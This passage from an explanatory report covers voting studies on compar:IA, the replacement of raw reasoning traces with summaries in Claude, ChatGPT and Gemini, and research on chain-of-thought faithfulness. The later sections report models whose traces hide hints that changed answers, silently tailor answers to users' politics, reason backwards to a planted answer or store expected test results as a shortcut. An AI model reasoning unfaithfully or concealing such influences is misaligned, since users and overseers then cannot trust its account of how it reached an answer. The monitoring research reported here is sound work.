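In those experiments, researchers set the tasks. Chen and colleagues, in a study that appeared in November 2026, used votes from compar:IA, where people mostly chose their own questions. A visitor enters a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can then vote for one answer or call them equal, and only afterwards learns which models wrote them.

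The site's cache created a randomized experiment. From March 2026, if a model had recently answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly showed the visitor either a fresh answer or a stored one. The stored answers were supposed to look streamed, but a bug shortened their pauses. Half of them filled their side of the screen within 0.3 seconds, while a typical fresh answer to those prompts took 4.3 seconds.

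In 474 votes that picked a winner between a stored answer and a fresh one, the stored answer won 22% of the time, although the site's designers had expected any advantage to go to faster answers. The main estimate uses 1,005 votes that were not ties, compares answers to the same prompt, and adjusts for which two models were competing. Showing a stored answer at once lowered its chance of winning such a vote by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4), so the true figure probably lies between 17 and 34 points.

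Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed to one visitor and when shown at once to another. These texts won 57% of the votes when streamed and 29% when shown at once. The lottery did not decide all of these appearances, so this comparison is less strictly random than the main one, but it rules out differences in wording as the explanation. Stale information does not explain the result either, since the penalty for stored answers was still 24.7 points without prompts that depended on the date.

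Visitors could give reasons for their votes, and these were about the text's content. Voters were 23.2 points less likely to call a text complete when it appeared all at once than when the same text was streamed. They were also 12.2 points more likely to call it superficial and 7.0 points more likely to call it incorrect.

The penalty for stored answers, which appeared instantly, came only partly from the contrast with a neighbouring answer that was still being written. Visitors gave a thumbs-up to 5.6% of individual answers when both answers in a pair were fresh. The rate was 3.0 points lower for a stored answer beside a fresh one, and 1.4 points lower when both were stored.

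The lottery covered only prompts that several people had entered in the same words. Many were short, such as a request for the capital of France, and the ten most common accounted for 62% of the answers in the lottery. Many of the site's visitors are students. The penalty could be much larger or smaller for someone who asks a long, original question in a product they use every day.

### Answers that take longer to write

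If watching an answer being written raises people's opinion of it, watching for longer might raise it further. Chen and colleagues tested this in 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which both answers were fresh. They measured how much longer each answer took than was usual for the same model in the same month, given the length of its text and reasoning. Comparing fast and slow answers without these adjustments would be misleading, because difficult questions get long answers and reasoning models tend to be both slow and good.

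Even that measure could reflect something about the question, so another estimate uses congestion. On a day when a model was slow for everyone else, it was likely to be slow for a given visitor too, whatever that visitor asked. This estimate shows no detectable benefit from slowness. Doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by somewhere between a loss of 5.4 points and a gain of 1.4.

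Longer waits did make visitors less likely to ask a second question. They asked one in 23.1% of these conversations, and doubling the wait lowered that chance by about 1.3 percentage points. (This is probably the source of the figure in the Taiwanese news report on chatbot design.) Nearly all of the drop came from very long waits. In the slowest tenth of conversations, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth.

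Chen and colleagues also found that users were less likely to continue after slow replies in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. They analysed 4,378,514 replies from April 2023 to July 2025. Users sent another message after 39.2% of replies. When a reply took roughly 2.7 times as long as similar ones, that chance fell by 1.3 percentage points, or by 1.8 points in the estimate based on congestion. The 1.8-point estimate is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests, because it came mainly from the older GPT-3.5 models and from replies later in a conversation, with no clear effect for GPT-4-class models. In compar:IA, only very long waits mattered much, whereas in WildChat most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next fastest (1.4 points), and it reached only 2.2 points in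 the slowest tenth. Users may also stop because they have the answer they needed, so fewer messages do not always mean a worse experience.

### Why this does not contradict the laboratory

In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, longer pauses made answers seem more thoughtful, but slower answers on compar:IA won no extra votes. The pauses in the experiment came only before the first word, while congestion on compar:IA lengthened the whole wait until the last word. That wait was often already long, with a median of 20 seconds per answer, whereas the effect in the experiment had levelled off by 9 seconds.

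The compar:IA arena shows neither answer until both models have begun, so if one model is slow to start, the visitor waits for both. A pause before the first word might make both answers seem more thoughtful, but it could not help one beat the other. The votes therefore can't test the effect Tan and colleagues reported.

The laboratory participants also rated thoughtfulness separately, whereas a vote combines everything a person likes or dislikes about two answers, so the small laboratory effect could easily disappear in it. The laboratory was also less likely to show people giving up, because participants had set tasks to finish, while visitors to compar:IA could leave.

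It is therefore possible that a short pause before an answer makes it seem more considered, that a very long wait drives people away, and that an answer loses votes when it appears all at once. No study has varied the pause and the streaming separately to see how they combine.

### Effort, easier reading or a stock answer

The arena result may be another case of the labor illusion, with streamed text looking like work in progress and an instant block looking effortless. But text that arrives at a comfortable pace may simply be easier to follow, as the comfort ratings in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggest. Under either explanation, the instant answer should lose, and both are consistent with slower streaming gaining no further advantage. Chen and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between the two.

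Whether streaming misleads people depends on why they vote for streamed text. If they think the model worked harder on it, they are mistaken, because the stored text was identical and the model had done the same work. Voting for it because it was easier to read involves no mistake about the system.

Some visitors may have guessed correctly that the answers were prepared in advance, since an answer that fills the screen in a third of a second looks prewritten. Their mistake would be to conclude that a prewritten answer must be worse.

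The 7-point rise in voters giving "incorrect" as a reason does not prove that they held a false belief, even though the words of the answers were the same. Voters chose these labels along with their vote, and nobody asked them whether a particular statement in the answer was true, so someone who disliked an answer for another reason may have ticked "incorrect" to justify the choice.

When one of two streamed answers was slow, visitors gave slightly more approval to the one that arrived first, so having longer to look at an answer did not generally hurt it. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the instant answer gave visitors more time to find its faults while the other was still arriving.

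Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test why people prefer text that unfolds gradually. Researchers would show everyone the same answers on the same schedules, some unfolding at a readable pace and others appearing mostly in a final burst. They would tell half the participants that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If this weakened the preference for unfolding text, the preference would be based at least partly on a belief that the pace reflects the model's effort. If it made no difference, easier reading would be the better explanation. Before asking for an overall opinion, the researchers would also ask participants how likely a specific claim was to be correct, which would measure belief directly.

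Until someone runs that test, companies have an incentive to replay stored answers at typing speed. Showing a stored answer all at once is more honest, but it lost votes, and replaying it might win them back. The replay would help users only if voters disliked instant answers because they are harder to read. A company could make reading easier without the pretence by labelling the answer as saved and still showing it at a comfortable pace.

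### Rankings built on votes

Sites such as compar:IA turn votes between anonymous answers into data for ranking models. *compar:IA* (2026), the designers' own account, describes a collection of several hundred thousand French-language prompts and interactions, with other languages to follow. The lottery shows that the same text can win or lose depending on how the site displays it, so a ranking doesn't measure only the quality of each model's text, as readers usually assume.

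The effect is large for these rankings, many of which use the Elo scale from chess. On that scale, a gap of d points gives the weaker side a 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) chance of winning. Cutting an even chance by 25.8 percentage points leaves 24.2%, which corresponds to a gap of about 200 Elo points. A model would fall that far only if the site showed each of its answers all at once and streamed all of its rivals' answers. The cache affected a minority of answers, and it distorts a ranking only to the extent that it affects some models more than others. A model that happened to receive many repeated prompts could still drop in the ranking for reasons unrelated to its writing.

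Analysts can correct for this by excluding cached answers, which are marked in the public compar:IA data. In October 2026, the developers also changed the site so that each answer streams at its own pace. Rankings already have to account for other influences on votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines formatting, length and vocabulary variety in 137,293 decisive French votes from the site. Chen and colleagues found that an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival won 13.9 percentage points more often. They recommend that arenas show every answer the same way, or record how each one appeared and adjust for it, as some already do for length.

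A ranking meant to measure the whole service would need a different correction. How an answer arrives is part of the service, so the score would include the display effect. It would also include the inconvenience of waiting, which votes largely don't measure. If both models take two minutes, one of them still wins the vote, even if the visitor then gives up and leaves. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest publishing the votes together with the share of users who ask a follow-up question.

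## Reasoning summaries in Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini can show a reasoning panel before an answer begins to stream, but the panel contains a summary of the reasoning trace, not the trace itself. The companies changed their policies several times between 2024 and 2026, so older descriptions may be out of date.

### From hidden traces to summaries

OpenAI hid the trace of its reasoning model o1 from the model's release in September 2024. In the announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI showcased o1's traces for several difficult problems, but said that users would see only a summary written by a model. It admitted that this had disadvantages, and said it was teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in the answer. Developers who used o1 through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' programs send text to a model, paid for every token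 of the trace but at first didn't receive even the summary, according to the Asimov's Addendum newsletter post *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025).

DeepSeek then released R1 and showed everyone the full trace, which proved popular. Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded the reasoning panel for its o3-mini model, as Jackson reported in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (2025). OpenAI called the result an "updated chain of thought", but it was still not the trace. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote "These aren't the raw CoTs" in a post that appears in Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025). The name misled at least one outlet, JikGuard, whose article *OpenAI's o3-mini now lets you see the AI's thought process* said the model had set out "every step in its chain of thought".

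Anthropic took the opposite course that same month, announcing in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) that it would show Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thought process "in raw form". If the thought process contained potentially harmful material, on subjects such as weapons or cyberattacks, Anthropic encrypted that part and told the user that the rest was not available. The company called the display a research preview and said it would revisit the decision for later models.

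Anthropic changed course three months later, when it released Claude 4 in May 2025 and the API began returning summaries, as Willison noted in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table* (2025). The change was small at first, since Anthropic said that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need summarizing. By November 2026, no one using Claude through the standard API could see any trace in full. Google also switched to summaries in May 2025, after previously showing developers the raw traces of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

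Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss, and running it on their own machine still gives them all the text it generates, including the trace. A company that builds a chat product on such a model can still hide the trace from its users, as OpenAI advises for gpt-oss. Operators therefore hide traces by choice, since the technology doesn't require it.

### What Anthropic sends to developers

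Anthropic explains its current policy in a guide for developers, Anthropic's *Thinking*. In the version from November 2026, one example asks Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The reply arrives in two blocks. The first, of type "thinking", contains a few lines of working:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last divisor, 21, is the result. The second block, of type "text", contains the answer for the user. It goes through the same method under a heading.

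Each thinking block also has a signature, a long string that contains an encrypted copy of the full trace, which the developer can't read. The developer's program sends the signature back with later messages, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic states in the same guide that the text in a thinking block is "never the raw chain of thought". A different model writes this text as a summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Anthropic describes Claude as working through a problem "in its own words", but the developer sees the summarizer's words. Nothing about the lines of division suggests that they are a summary. Another sample block begins "Let me break this down" and continues in the first person, so a reader would naturally assume that "me" refers to the model that answered the question.

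The sample code could encourage that mistake. On this page, the code prints the label "Thinking:" before the summary. On Anthropic's older page about extended thinking, as of September 2026, the code still printed "Thinking summary:" before the same kind of text. A developer who copies the code from this page gives users the less accurate label.

Developers can choose among three display settings, none of which returns the trace:

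- **"Summarized"** returns the summary.
- **"Omitted"** returns an empty thinking block with only the signature. This is the default on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.
- **"Updates"**, which Anthropic is still testing, hides the reasoning but returns short progress notes.

The main benefit of omitting the summary is that the server can start streaming the answer sooner. It doesn't save money, because Anthropic charges for every token of the full reasoning trace under all three settings. The number of tokens billed therefore doesn't match the text the developer receives, but a separate field reports how many of those tokens were reasoning.

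Newer Claude models may skip reasoning on an easy question, in which case they return no thinking block. An empty thinking block therefore indicates that the model did reason but its reasoning is hidden. A program can use this difference to display a "thinking" label only when the model has reasoned.

Some Claude models also write progress notes between tool calls to tell the person watching what they have just found and what they will do next. In Anthropic's example, a model fixing a login problem writes, "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token." The developer receives only a summary of this note. Under the "summarized" setting, the notes look the same as summaries of reasoning, so a product may display both in one panel. A user reading that panel can't tell which lines come from the model's reasoning and which come from notes it wrote for the user.

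In older Claude models, up to and including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the first few lines of a reasoning summary are more detailed than the rest. A reader who judges the whole summary by these lines will think it follows the reasoning trace more closely than it does.

### What OpenAI and Google send

OpenAI's policy for developers is similar. According to the June 2026 version of its *Reasoning models*, OpenAI does not expose the reasoning trace and sends a summary only if the developer asks for one. Some developers must first verify their organization. If the model reaches its token limit while it is still reasoning, the developer can pay for the trace without getting an answer.

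OpenAI's sample question is "What is the capital of France?" The model's answer is six words long, "The capital of France is Paris", but the reasoning summary, titled "Answering a simple question", has more than 70 words of first-person text. It mentions the city's history, art and culture, and describes considering whether to add "just a hint of that charm" before deciding to answer directly. The summary reads like a person talking to themselves, and nothing in it indicates that a second model may have condensed or reworded the reasoning.

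OpenAI explains in its guide to gpt-oss that the summarizer model behind ChatGPT and the API also reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content. So when a step is missing from a summary, the reader can't tell whether it was left out as unimportant or blocked as harmful.

Reasoning summaries are sometimes empty. Developers who complained about this with o3 were still asking about it when GPT-5.2 came out, and a reply in the thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* described occasional empty summaries as expected. The problem has hampered research. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) asks about reasoning, but it graded only the final legal assessments that OpenAI models gave on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The paper explains that the trace was unavailable, the summary was often empty, and any summary would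 be a compressed and possibly unfaithful digest, which left "nothing reliable to score".

Summaries are also optional in Google's Gemini API. As of September 2026, Google charged for the model's full "thoughts" even though the API returned only a summary of them. Google's terminology is clearer than its competitors' because it calls the feature "thought summaries", and most of its sample code prints a label containing the word "summary". Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a separate summarizer, but Google is less clear about what writes the summaries. According to its API guide, thinking models generate full thoughts and "then output summaries", which could mean that the same model writes them or that another one does.

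Gemini may also give developers an empty summary. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers a newer version of the interface, lists three possible causes: the developer's settings, too little reasoning to summarize, and content, such as internal image data, that may have no text summary. An encrypted signature is always present, even when the model has barely reasoned.

### Labels in the consumer apps

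These rules apply to developers, and API defaults do not determine what the companies' own chat apps display. For example, Claude's newer models send developers no summary by default, but people who use the Claude app can still open a panel and read one.

Anthropic's *Using extended thinking*, a help page for users of the app, describes a "Thinking" indicator with a timer and, above the answer, a section also labelled "Thinking". Clicking on it reveals a "thought process summary". The word "summary" therefore appears in the help page but not in the label, and most people who open the panel will never read the help page. (The May 2026 version of the page still referred to Claude 4 models, so its wording may lag behind the app.)

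If Anthropic's safety systems flag part of the reasoning, the panel displays a message that the rest is not available. Users get no such message when the summarizer leaves out parts of the reasoning simply to shorten the text.

The help page also recommends opening the panel to understand how Claude reached its conclusion, which it calls valuable for "learning and verification". The panel can help a user notice that Claude misread the question, but it is a poor tool for verification because the summary may leave out the step that went wrong. Anthropic warned in 2025 that models very often base decisions on factors they don't mention even in the full trace.

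When OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's panel with o3-mini in February 2025, it opened from a dropdown that showed how long the model had taken. Gemini's app uses the word "thinking" for a different feature. In May 2026, Android Authority reported that Google was adding a "Thinking level" control with two options, Standard and Extended. The control adjusts how much the model reasons, and choosing Extended doesn't necessarily show the user more of the reasoning.

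Companies use "thinking" for the trace, for its summary and for a setting that changes the trace's length. When a panel labelled "Thinking" holds a summary, the label is accurate but incomplete. The text normally does derive from the trace, but anyone who relies on the panel as a record needs to know that it is a summary.

### The complaints about Gemini

In 2025, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning traces with summaries. The developers who objected had been reading the traces, knew they were now seeing summaries, and wanted the traces back. VentureBeat reported that users on Google's developer forum called the change a "massive regression". One wrote that they could no longer diagnose problems accurately. Another described having to guess why the model had failed, which led to repeated and frustrating attempts at a fix.

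Even a good summary of a model's reasoning can omit the cause of a failure, because it keeps the main line of argument and the cause is often a passing assumption. For example, a developer's program might use a model to compare suppliers' prices and pick the wrong supplier because the model assumed all the prices were in euros. A developer who finds that assumption in the full trace can quickly fix the problem by adding the currency to the instructions. A summary might mention only that the model compared the prices and chose the lowest, which is accurate but doesn't help the developer find the error.

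The loss was greater for people building agents, which are programs that let a model use tools over many steps. One developer said the traces had "helped enormously" in tuning them. An early mistake can affect every later step, and it may be hard to locate from the final result.

Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and did not affect the model's performance. He said that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app, and that the summaries were a first step towards letting programs retrieve reasoning through the API, which had not been possible before. Kilpatrick largely agreed with the developers' central complaint, calling the value of raw thoughts "clear" and saying they might one day become a critical requirement for all AI systems. He said restoring them in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, was "something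 we can explore".

The change was "purely cosmetic" for the model, which went on generating the same kind of trace as before, but developers lost information they had been using to make decisions. More than a year later, Google's API still returned only summaries, and Google advised developers in its guide to "carefully analyze" those summaries when they got unexpected results.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks the traces are less useful than the complaints suggest. He told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of them, and that DeepSeek-R1 produces 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem. A summary may be easier to follow, just as a teacher who solved a problem after many false starts will present a cleaner solution to the class. This is a good argument for showing ordinary users a summary, but a summary does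 not help a developer who is looking for a false start in the model's reasoning.

### The dispute over Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, runs on the programmer's own computer, where it reads and edits files and runs commands. It saves a record of each session to disk. In 2026, two disputes arose over how it displays reasoning.

The first began when a user analysed months of these records and concluded that Claude's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. Anthropic had also stopped showing the reasoning in many sessions, and the user believed it had done so to keep customers from noticing the cut. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing on Hacker News as bcherny, denied that the two were connected. He called hiding the reasoning "a UI-only change" that avoided the delay of producing summaries most people didn't look at. Users could restore the summaries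 with the showThinkingSummaries setting. Cherny added that the saved sessions contained no raw reasoning when the reasoning was hidden, which had probably distorted the analysis.

Cherny also confirmed that Anthropic had changed how much Claude reasoned. In early February, it began letting the model set how long it reasoned, and in early March it lowered the default effort level to medium. The user was therefore right that something besides the display had changed, though this doesn't establish how much less Claude reasoned or why Anthropic hid the text. Because the reasoning was hidden, customers found it hard to tell whether Claude was reasoning less or the interface was just showing less of it. A count of reasoning tokens for each reply, like the one Anthropic gives developers who use the API, would have helped them tell without revealing the trace.

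Several people who replied to bcherny said why they read the reasoning. One used it to stop Claude when it was heading in the wrong direction. Another often realized while reading that they had left an instruction out of their request. A third used a program that searched the text for certain words. When "pragmatic" appeared, the program interrupted Claude and told it to make the correct fix instead of the pragmatic one. The text can be useful in these ways even if it is an imperfect account of the computation, as long as it often gives early warning of what the model will do.

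The second dispute, in June 2026, was about whether the displayed text was the model's reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna described opening the saved sessions expecting to find the reasoning, and finding thinking blocks with a 600-character signature and no text. Pressing Ctrl+O in Claude Code brought up text, but according to Anthropic's documentation this was a summary. McCanna warned other programmers to learn this before they "promise anyone an audit trail", meaning a record that lets someone later reconstruct what an agent did and why.

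Anthropic's documentation had disclosed the summaries and the separate summarizing model since May 2025, when Willison quoted it. McCanna accepted that the information was there but called the wording "awfully indirect" and said that a reader could easily miss it. The product's own terms, however, suggested that the model's actual thinking was available. "Extended thinking" was Anthropic's name for a way of running the model, but users had come to use it for the text on the screen as well, and the saved files had blocks named "thinking".

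The summarizer works from a real trace, unlike the model that wrote fake summaries for a developer on OpenAI's forum, so "not authentic" goes too far if it means that the text was made up. But McCanna is right that a summary can't replace the original in an audit. If an agent deletes the wrong file, its owner can produce the instructions it received, the command it ran and the result, but not the text the model generated between the instructions and the command. The signature contains an encrypted copy of that text, so it may be on the owner's disk, but only Anthropic can decrypt it.

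McCanna also wrote that customers could get the full reasoning under an enterprise agreement. By November, Anthropic's guide stated that no display setting returns the full reasoning. The new wording is much harder to misread than the sentence McCanna had complained about, but only people who read developer documentation will see it.

### Why companies hide the trace

Companies have given several reasons for hiding traces, and they don't all support the same display. The simplest is convenience. Kilpatrick and Cherny both said that few people read the reasoning, and leaving it out makes the answer start sooner. This justifies closing the panel by default, but not replacing the trace with a summary, since producing the summary caused the delay Cherny wanted to avoid. One programmer asked Cherny for the unsummarized reasoning for that reason.

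#### Copying by rivals

OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding o1's raw reasoning in 2024. The main concern is distillation, in which a company trains a smaller, cheaper model on the output of a more capable one. Reasoning traces are especially valuable for this because they contain the steps as well as the result. Simon Willison, who builds software with language models, interpreted the phrase the same way in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, as a wish to stop other models from being trained on reasoning work that OpenAI had paid for. He was "not at all happy" with the decision.

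Hiding the trace makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to create R1, according to Asimov's Addendum. OpenAI had published only a few of o1's traces, as examples, so if the accusation is correct, DeepSeek presumably learned a good deal from answers without traces. The same post argues that competitive pressure shouldn't override the disclosure that public trust requires. Both sides have a point, because the detail that lets a developer find a mistaken assumption is also what a rival would want to train on.

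Anthropic also guards against users getting the reasoning by other means. It warns that several recent Claude models may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer. In 2025 the company had suggested a possible compromise, in which a model would keep its thoughts private by default but always be truthful when asked about them.

#### Misuse

A reasoning trace can contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. It can also show how the model applies its safety rules, which might help someone get around them. Anthropic raised both problems when it released Claude 3.7, and it has given "preventing misuse" as a reason for summaries since Claude 4. OpenAI also cites safety in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*.

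A company can address the first problem without summarizing everything. With Claude 3.7, Anthropic withheld only the harmful passages, which it expected to do rarely, and showed the rest of the trace. The second problem is harder to solve by cutting passages, because an attacker could learn from how a model handles an ordinary borderline request even if no single sentence is dangerous.

#### Pressure to look good

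OpenAI's most distinctive argument for hiding reasoning traces from users is that it helps the company supervise the model. OpenAI wants to read traces for signs of trouble, such as a plan to manipulate the user, and that works only if the model writes freely. If OpenAI trained the traces to be polite and follow its policies, the model might learn to leave out the incriminating parts while behaving just as badly. OpenAI therefore decided not to train them on policies or user preferences. The resulting traces may contain things the company would not want to publish, so it doesn't show them to users.

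The last step is the weakest, because a company could show the trace and still refuse to train on it. Anthropic, for example, showed Claude 3.7's reasoning without giving it the usual character training, and warned that users might find the result detached and frustrating. But users complain about what they can see, and screenshots of embarrassing traces spread quickly, so a company that receives enough complaints will be tempted to clean the traces up. Anthropic also raised a more speculative worry, that a model might learn during training that people will see its reasoning and begin to hide some of it.

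Hiding the trace reduces that temptation. But it also means outsiders can't see whether the company has kept its traces free of such training, or whether they still contain the warning signs that justified hiding them. The public has to trust the company on this, though people might be able to check it if the traces were visible.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the summaries shown to users are a small fraction of the length of the hidden reasoning. A short summary can still be good, but someone who sees only the summary can't judge what it left out. Asimov's Addendum pointed out in 2025 that outsiders had few tools for testing how well summaries match the hidden reasoning.

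The post proposes giving different people different levels of access. Businesses that use a model for critical work would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test whether traces predict bad behaviour, and regulators would be able to audit decisions in high-risk systems. This would answer some of the companies' objections better than showing traces to the public could. A regulator bound by confidentiality is unlikely to train a rival model, and a trace that only a few researchers can read won't draw many complaints about its tone. Business customers are the difficult case, since some may also be competitors.

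## Whether the full reasoning text shows how the answer was reached

Even if Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini showed their full reasoning traces, users couldn't tell by reading them whether the traces accurately reflected how the model reached its answer. Researchers usually test this by changing the question or the trace and checking how that affects the answer.

### The hint experiment

The best-known test plants a hint in a multiple-choice question. It has four steps:

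1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. Keep the cases where the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those traces mention the hint.

Suppose researchers try this with 200 questions. With the hint added, the model keeps its answer on 140, switches to the hinted option on 50 and switches to some other option on 10. The researchers count only the 50, because the hint probably caused those switches. If 20 of those traces mention the professor, the rate is 20/50, or 40%. In the other 30, a reader would find an argument for a wrong answer and no mention of the hint that probably prompted it. Answers sometimes change for other reasons, as in the 10 switches to other options, so a few of the 50 might have changed without the hint.

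Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news summary of their work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had apparently changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's trace mentioned it in 39%.

Those figures describe two models from early 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions ranging from general academic subjects to graduate-level science. Young set the temperature to zero to limit random changes. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, not counting a sixth kind of hint that only reordered the options and rarely worked. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace presented the hint as something the answer depended on.

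The full reasoning text showed how the answer was reached in 69.7% of cases overall. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 84.9%. Model size was a poor predictor of the rate. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

The results also depended on the kind of hint and the method of judging. Young's second method searched each trace for telltale words, then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

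| Hint | Answers it changed | Rate, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Rate, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags around the question contain it as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
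| Someone found it by unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The definition made a large difference for the professor's hint. The word search accepted any trace that mentioned what a professor believed, while Claude Sonnet 4 looked for reasoning that relied on that belief. Many traces evidently mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly double its 2025 result, but this is not good evidence that reasoning traces have become more faithful. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge counted more kinds of statements as acknowledging a hint, and the company serving the model may have updated it.

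Young also searched the answers for the telltale words. They appeared in roughly 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers, and gpt-oss-120b's answers never contained them. An answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't have to give its sources, so Young goes too far in taking this gap as a sign that models suppress the information. Still, users who could read the full trace would often learn about an influence that the answer leaves out.

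### Influences the user didn't type

In everyday use, an answer is more likely to be swayed by information about the user than by a planted answer key. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer open-weight models with cues about a person's views. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model has information about the user's politics. The cue was either a plain summary of the person's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. It was placed in the user's message or returned as the result of a tool call.

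Gema and colleagues then checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, traces recorded this decision most often when the user's message stated the preference plainly, and least often when the model had to infer it from raw tool output.

They also calculated how often a model tailored its answer silently, meaning that the trace didn't record the decision. If an answer follows the preference with probability f, and the trace records the decision in a share v of those cases, the silent rate is f(1 − v). For example, a model that follows the preference half the time, with the trace recording the decision in 60% of those cases, tailors 20% of its answers silently. In every model, silent tailoring was more common for cues from tools, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

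Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed this gap in seven of them. But in four of these, it narrowed mainly because silent tailoring became more common for cues in the user's message.

Agents use tools to retrieve emails, web pages and stored notes about the user. The trace is therefore least likely to reveal the influence of information that the user did not type and may not know the model has, even though that is when the user most needs the trace to reveal it.

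### Through the trace or around it

The hint experiment checks only whether the hint appears in the trace. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a trace without the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any account in ordinary sentences has to compress the computation. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Hints also appeared in traces much more often when models could generate more text, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

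Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a definition that doesn't depend on hints. They call the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer through the trace (P → C → A). In unfaithful reasoning, some of its effect takes a shortcut around the trace (P → A). A faithful trace has to meet three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace is enough to predict the answer. In mathematical terms, the uncertainty about A given C, written H(A | C), is low. A trace that consists of "Let me weigh the options carefully" fails.
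- **Completeness:** once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing to the prediction, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. A hint that changes the answer but leaves the trace as it was violates this condition.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

Anthropic's example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 can illustrate necessity. The first step gives a remainder of 147. If a researcher changes this to 148, a model that relies on its written steps will answer 2 instead of 21. If the model still answers 21, it may have found the answer without using the written steps, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. Edits are also hard to interpret because they can produce text unlike anything the model would write itself.

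Jia and colleagues estimate these properties by blocking the model's access to the prompt or the trace while it generates the answer, and by measuring how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each. They checked the measures on two models whose traces mentioned a hint's influence at rates of 89.4% and 54.3%. The measures based on uncertainty and sensitivity ranked the two models correctly, but a measure of necessity based on blocking the trace ranked them in the wrong order. This is a modest test, because with only two models a measure has an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck.

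The same idea can be used in training. When Jia and colleagues discouraged a model from going directly from prompt to answer during training, its shortcuts became more visible in the traces, such as writing a program that stored the expected test results. Their method does not reward any particular wording, so it avoids the danger OpenAI saw in training models to produce traces that look good.

Even a trace that meets all three conditions can leave out why the model reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4" and wrote a derivation ending in 4. An analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, choosing the intermediate value 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. The final answer may well depend on the 0.8 in the text, but the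 text doesn't show how the model chose it. Zaman and Srivastava likewise found that a hint can change the answer by changing the trace, even when the trace doesn't mention the hint.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes which steps a model took from why it gave its answer. A full trace can be good evidence of the steps but poor evidence of the reason.

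### The case against calling traces thoughts

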